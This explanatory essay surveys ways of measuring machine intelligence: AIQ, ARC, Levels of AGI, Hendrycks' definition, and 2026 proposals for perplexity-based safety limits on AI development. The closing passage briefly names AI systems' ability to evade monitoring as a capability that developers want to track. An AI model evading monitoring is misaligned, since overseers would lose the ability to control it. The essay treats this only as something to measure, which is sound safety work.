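As a target for AI developers, the measure is useful mainly for its emphasis on breadth. A laboratory that took the formula literally could raise its score more by slightly improving a system's play at very simple games than by building one that discovers medicines. The June 2026 Google DeepMind report by Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, avoids this problem by using the score only as conceptual grounding for thinking about what happens as the range of relevant tasks grows.

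The report suggests that readers who find the set of all computable tasks too broad could limit it to tasks of "current and future human interest". A strict limit would invalidate many of AIXI's optimality guarantees, so the report also mentions a softer version that changes only the probabilities. Its working definition of superintelligence already refers to human interests, since it requires a system to outperform large groups of experts at virtually everything people do. The report gives the example of tens of thousands of experts working together on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010.

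## Tests built on the formal definition, and rival definitions

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that others could turn into an effective test. Building such a test raises three problems: the list of environments is endless, no program can compute their complexities, and an environment program may never return a reward. In 2011 Legg and Joel Veness, who had helped to build MC-AIXI-CTW, worked around all three.

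### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

Legg and Veness proposed the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ) in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. It is an agent's average reward over a random sample of environments:

AIQ(π) = (1/N) × Σ V(π, pᵢ)

Here N is the number of programs in the sample, and V(π, pᵢ) is the reward that agent π collects in one trial with program pᵢ. The tester draws each program by generating random bits until they form a complete one. Short programs come up more often, so the formula needs no separate weights. The tester also never has to calculate an environment's complexity, as the older C-test required. The C-test's designers had to run more than two trillion programs to find the complexity of one with 15 symbols.

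The reference machine was a version of BF, a programming language with eight commands, to which Legg and Veness added a command for writing a random symbol. In each cycle, a program can read the agent's actions and writes an observation and a reward between −100 and +100. One very short program copies the latest action to the reward, so an agent does best by always choosing the highest-numbered action. Legg and Veness discarded any program that took more than 1,000 steps in a cycle, which removed the ones that never stop. They ran the others twice, reversing the sign of every reward the second time, so an agent that acts at random scores 0 on average.

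They tested six agents. In trials of 100,000 cycles, the agents finished in this order, from lowest to highest:

| Agent | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Random | At random |
| Freq | Usually takes the action with the highest average reward so far, ignoring observations |
| Q(0) | Uses Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action after each observation |
| Q(λ) | Does the same, but also gives credit for a reward to earlier actions |
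| HLQ(λ) | Does the same, but adjusts its own learning rate |
| MC-AIXI | Uses context trees and Monte Carlo tree search |

Legg and Veness expected this order. In shorter trials MC-AIXI lost its lead, because its more complex model takes longer to learn. It scored higher when it searched more before each action, but a longer memory helped only up to a fairly modest length.

The result is reassuring, since a test using a badly chosen language could have ranked the agents in the wrong order. But a test can rank six simple agents correctly and still measure nothing broader than skill at finding short patterns. Legg and Veness accept that no experiment could prove a test of intelligence correct.

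Ondřej Vadinský later repeated the experiments. With the original settings, the agents ranked in the same order, though in the longest trials the simpler agents scored about one point lower than before and MC-AIXI about four points lower. But the ranking changed when he varied the number of available actions, although Legg and Veness had found that this made no qualitative difference. Vadinský (2016), in *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System*, suggests that the agents' settings may have been too closely tuned to the five-action version.

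Those settings strongly affected the scores. Vadinský tried 840 versions of MC-AIXI, which averaged 47.5 in the longest trials. Versions that looked only one step ahead averaged 39.8, while those that looked two to five steps ahead averaged 49.5. Averages for smaller groups of versions ranged from 26.8 to 51.9. The gaps between different kinds of agent were smaller. In *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018), Vadinský concludes that the test seems reliable but depends on the reference machine and its settings, and may be too simple to distinguish agents well.

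It is also unclear what a good score would be. If an environment's rewards do not depend on what the agent does, a second run with the sign of the rewards reversed cancels the first. Such environments add nothing to any agent's score, so even a perfect agent would score below 100.

Vadinský and Zeman (2024), in *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, compared Q-learning, a method from 1989, with two deep reinforcement learning methods. One was proximal policy optimisation, which OpenAI introduced in 2017 and developers later used to train language models. Scores differed widely after short training, but all three methods reached similar top scores when given enough training. Neural networks handle images and language far better than the table of values that Q-learning uses, so an AIQ score apparently measures little of the abilities that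 set recent systems apart.

### People and Q-learning on the same test

A test meant for every kind of agent should also work for people. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, designed an "anytime" test that adapts the complexity of its tasks to the agent and that an examiner can stop at any moment. Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, gave a simplified version to 20 university staff and doctoral students and to a Q-learning program.

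The player moves between cells on a screen. Two characters, Good and Evil, repeat fixed sequences of moves and leave positive and negative rewards in the cells they visit. The player has to work out which is which and where Good will go next. The researchers used neutral symbols because a skull for Evil would have helped only the human players. Each player completed seven exercises with three to nine cells, 350 moves in total.

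On a scale from −1 to 1, where random play averages 0, Q-learning scored 0.259 and the people scored 0.237, a difference that was not statistically significant. With so few people, the results are also compatible with a true human lead of about 0.05, but not with the large lead one would expect from their other abilities.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues wrote that they "do not consider Q-learning very intelligent", and that the test was probably not general enough. They did not conclude that the program was as intelligent as a university lecturer. They had given it some advantages, such as settings chosen from 400 combinations after long trials in similar environments. But they suspected that the main fault was how the test selected environments. It favoured simple ones, which produce mostly simple patterns and leave little room for social skills or for building on earlier knowledge.

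Legg and Veness instead objected that the test used small random mazes, not programs from a universal language, and suspected that the resulting patterns suited algorithms better than people. This is a fair defence of the formal measure, since the experiment only loosely approximated it. However, their own sample of programs has a related weakness. Almost 40% had ten symbols or fewer, and the very shortest were not interesting. At about 30 symbols, many environments already seemed incomprehensible to Legg and Veness themselves. A person's knowledge of objects, language and other people would be of little use in either the shortest programs or the longer ones.

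Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, proposed using games as the environments. People design games to be learnable but not trivial, and random programs are rarely both. But the designers' tastes then influence the score, as a theorist's tastes do when the theorist chooses a reference machine that encodes our world.

More recently, in *SuperARC*, Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues used the mathematics of program length to test leading language models. The models must find compressed descriptions of data and predict how it continues. The problems increase in complexity, and none are about human culture. Like the C-test, this test focuses on finding patterns. Legg and Veness had objected that the C-test was incomplete because an agent that only predicts sequences never has to explore.

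### Skill and the efficiency of learning

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a high score on any task, or any set of tasks, can be misleading. Developers can "buy" skill by building in knowledge or supplying enormous amounts of practice. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, given what the system already knew and how much experience it needed. Leaving out the weights for different tasks and training materials, each task contributes

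generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is the part of a solution that the training examples do not already contain. Suppose two programs reach the same standard at a new card game, so a measure of skill alone would score them equally. The game has a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, and both programs start with prior knowledge of 0.2. The first needs experience of 0.1, while the second needs 1.0 because it retains little of its experience. The game then contributes 0.6/(0.2 + 0.1) = 2 to the first program's score and 0.6/(0.2 + 1.0) = 0.5 to the second's.

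Chollet's definition rates an agent with a great deal of built-in knowledge differently from the Legg–Hutter measure, which adds up reward across environments. A lookup table that already contained every right answer would have nothing left to learn. But Chollet also measures knowledge and difficulty by the length of programs, so the exact quantities are again incomputable and depend on the choice of programming language.

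Chollet tests the idea with puzzles called ARC, or ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that links the grids in each pair and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only basic knowledge such as counting, simple geometry and the persistence of objects. The language model GPT-3 solved none of them in 2020, and GPT-4o solved about 5% in 2024. In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with about 170 times as much computation.

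OpenAI had trained that version of o3 on three quarters of the public training puzzles, so its score reflected both efficient learning and relevant experience, and nobody outside the company could tell how much each contributed. The organisers released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025, when leading models scored in the low single figures. GPT-5.2 passed 50% that December, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached about 85% two months later. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with short games without instructions, so the player has to discover the goal by acting. This brings ARC closer to Legg and Hutter's idea of an agent in an unknown environment, although people still choose the games.

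The rapid gains may have come from models getting much better at learning new rules from a few examples, which is what the puzzles were meant to test. Or developers may have given models so much practice on similar puzzles that the test puzzles were no longer new. Under Chollet's definition, deciding between these explanations requires knowing what the model had seen and how much it had to work out for itself. The percentage of puzzles solved does not show either.

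### Adaptation with too little knowledge and time

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, objects to any definition of intelligence based on performance. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Wang defends a definition he has used since the 1990s, that intelligence is the capacity to adapt to the environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. A system working under these conditions has limited processing power, must respond to problems that arrive at any time, and may meet problems its designers never foresaw.

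Wang's definition excludes AIXI because AIXI has unlimited time to calculate, even though it lacks knowledge. It also excludes a sorting program, which already has a complete method and enough time to carry it out. Bounded optimality also accounts for limited resources, but it defines the best program relative to a specified class of environments. Wang's system has no such class, so it can only use its past experience as a guide and revise its beliefs when that guide proves wrong.

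By this definition, an agent that had only just begun to learn could be highly intelligent and bad at nearly everything. Wang accepts this and treats skill as something intelligence produces over time. The definition therefore helps little in judging what a machine can do today. It also yields no single score, so two researchers who accept it might still disagree about which of two systems adapts better.

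Wang argues more broadly that different definitions of intelligence lead to different research programmes. Researchers who define intelligence as what the brain does will build detailed models of neurons, those who define it as humanlike behaviour will try to build systems that pass Turing's test, and those who define it as problem-solving will try to build systems that beat experts. Wang holds that success in one programme need not bring the others closer to their goals. If that is right, AIXI could give a shared statement of the problem only to researchers who already agreed on what they were trying to build.

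Recent history counts partly against this claim. Developers trained language models to predict text, and the same models then did well at conversation, examinations and programming, which Wang would assign to different research programmes. The claim holds up better for learning during use. The weights of most language models stop changing when training ends, and the models then adapt only to their current input. A laboratory that accepted Wang's definition would have treated that as a central defect from the start.

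### Measuring machines against people

Much of the debate about artificial general intelligence (AGI) compares machines with people instead of using universal environments. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed rating a system by its generality and its performance. An "emerging" system does about as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "competent" one does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the top 10%, a "virtuoso" one reaches the top 1%, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. The chess program Stockfish is superhuman at one task, and the researchers rated the 2023 version of ChatGPT as emerging across many.

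Legg co-wrote *Levels of AGI*, which rates machines by percentiles of skilled adults. This compares a machine with a human population, and he and Hutter had objected to IQ in 2007 for making that kind of comparison. The change seems reasonable because the purpose is different. An employer or a government wants to know which human work a system can do, and could not learn that from a score averaged over random programs. But the scale cannot rank two superhuman systems, and *Levels of AGI* does not specify the tasks that a general system must perform.

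*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from an established psychological theory of human cognition, including reasoning, mathematics, working memory and speed, and gives each a weight of 10%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 just under 60%. Both scored zero for storing long-term memories. A single average hides this weakness, and Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system could score 90% overall and still have a kind of amnesia.

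Giving every ability equal weight is as much a choice as basing weights on program length. A system that scores 70% in every ability gets the same total as one with full marks in seven and nothing in the other three, although only the first is versatile. A list of human abilities can also measure how a system works more than what it can achieve, which Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid. For example, a machine that kept good written notes might get a low mark for long-term memory even though it could get by with little of its own.

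### Limits based on perplexity

The choice of measure became a practical question in November 2026, when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that AI developers use perplexity to compare their progress and set shared safety standards. Developers would agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross them until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Eight days later, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want safeguards in place before each step up in capability.

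Perplexity is another way of stating log-loss, which developers reduce in pretraining:

perplexity = 2^(average loss in bits)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/8 has a loss of 3 bits and a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words.

Log-loss is also the natural score for Solomonoff induction. Solomonoff's predictor would rank first on log-loss averaged over the universal prior, just as AIXI ranks first on the Legg–Hutter measure. The resemblance is mathematical and is not evidence that OpenAI took its measure from the theory. Pachocki supports the equivalence of prediction and compression with Claude Shannon's 1948 source coding theorem, which predates Solomonoff's work.

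The theory helps explain two of the measure's difficulties. Developers do not know how low perplexity can go, because the shortest possible encoding of a fixed text is the shortest program that prints it, and no program can compute that length in general. Someone also has to choose the text, much as a theorist has to choose a reference machine. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that OpenAI measured 13 models on material from its own codebase. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Because the material came from one company's code, the results do not show how much of this improvement extends to other subjects.

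Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own figures, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, these are that loss does not register gains from reinforcement learning, that developers can shift the figure by changing how they train or test a model, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. The summary includes figures for four OpenAI models, with a capability index on which higher is better:

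| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best predictor of the four but came third on the index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. In AIXI's terms, perplexity measures how well a system predicts but not how well it chooses actions.

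Developers could also easily game the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that developers could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. It would give almost no probability to any word containing that letter, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be far worse than its abilities would suggest. Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who considers such a limit much better than limiting computing power alone, because a large part of recent progress seems to come from using that power more efficiently.

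Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity doesn't capture advances made outside pretraining, and the proposal mentions "other measurements". Kaplan's objections are therefore strongest against a limit based on perplexity alone. Anthropic wants to track general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. A developer could make progress on any one of these without making progress on another, so the companies would still have to agree on which increase should trigger a pause.
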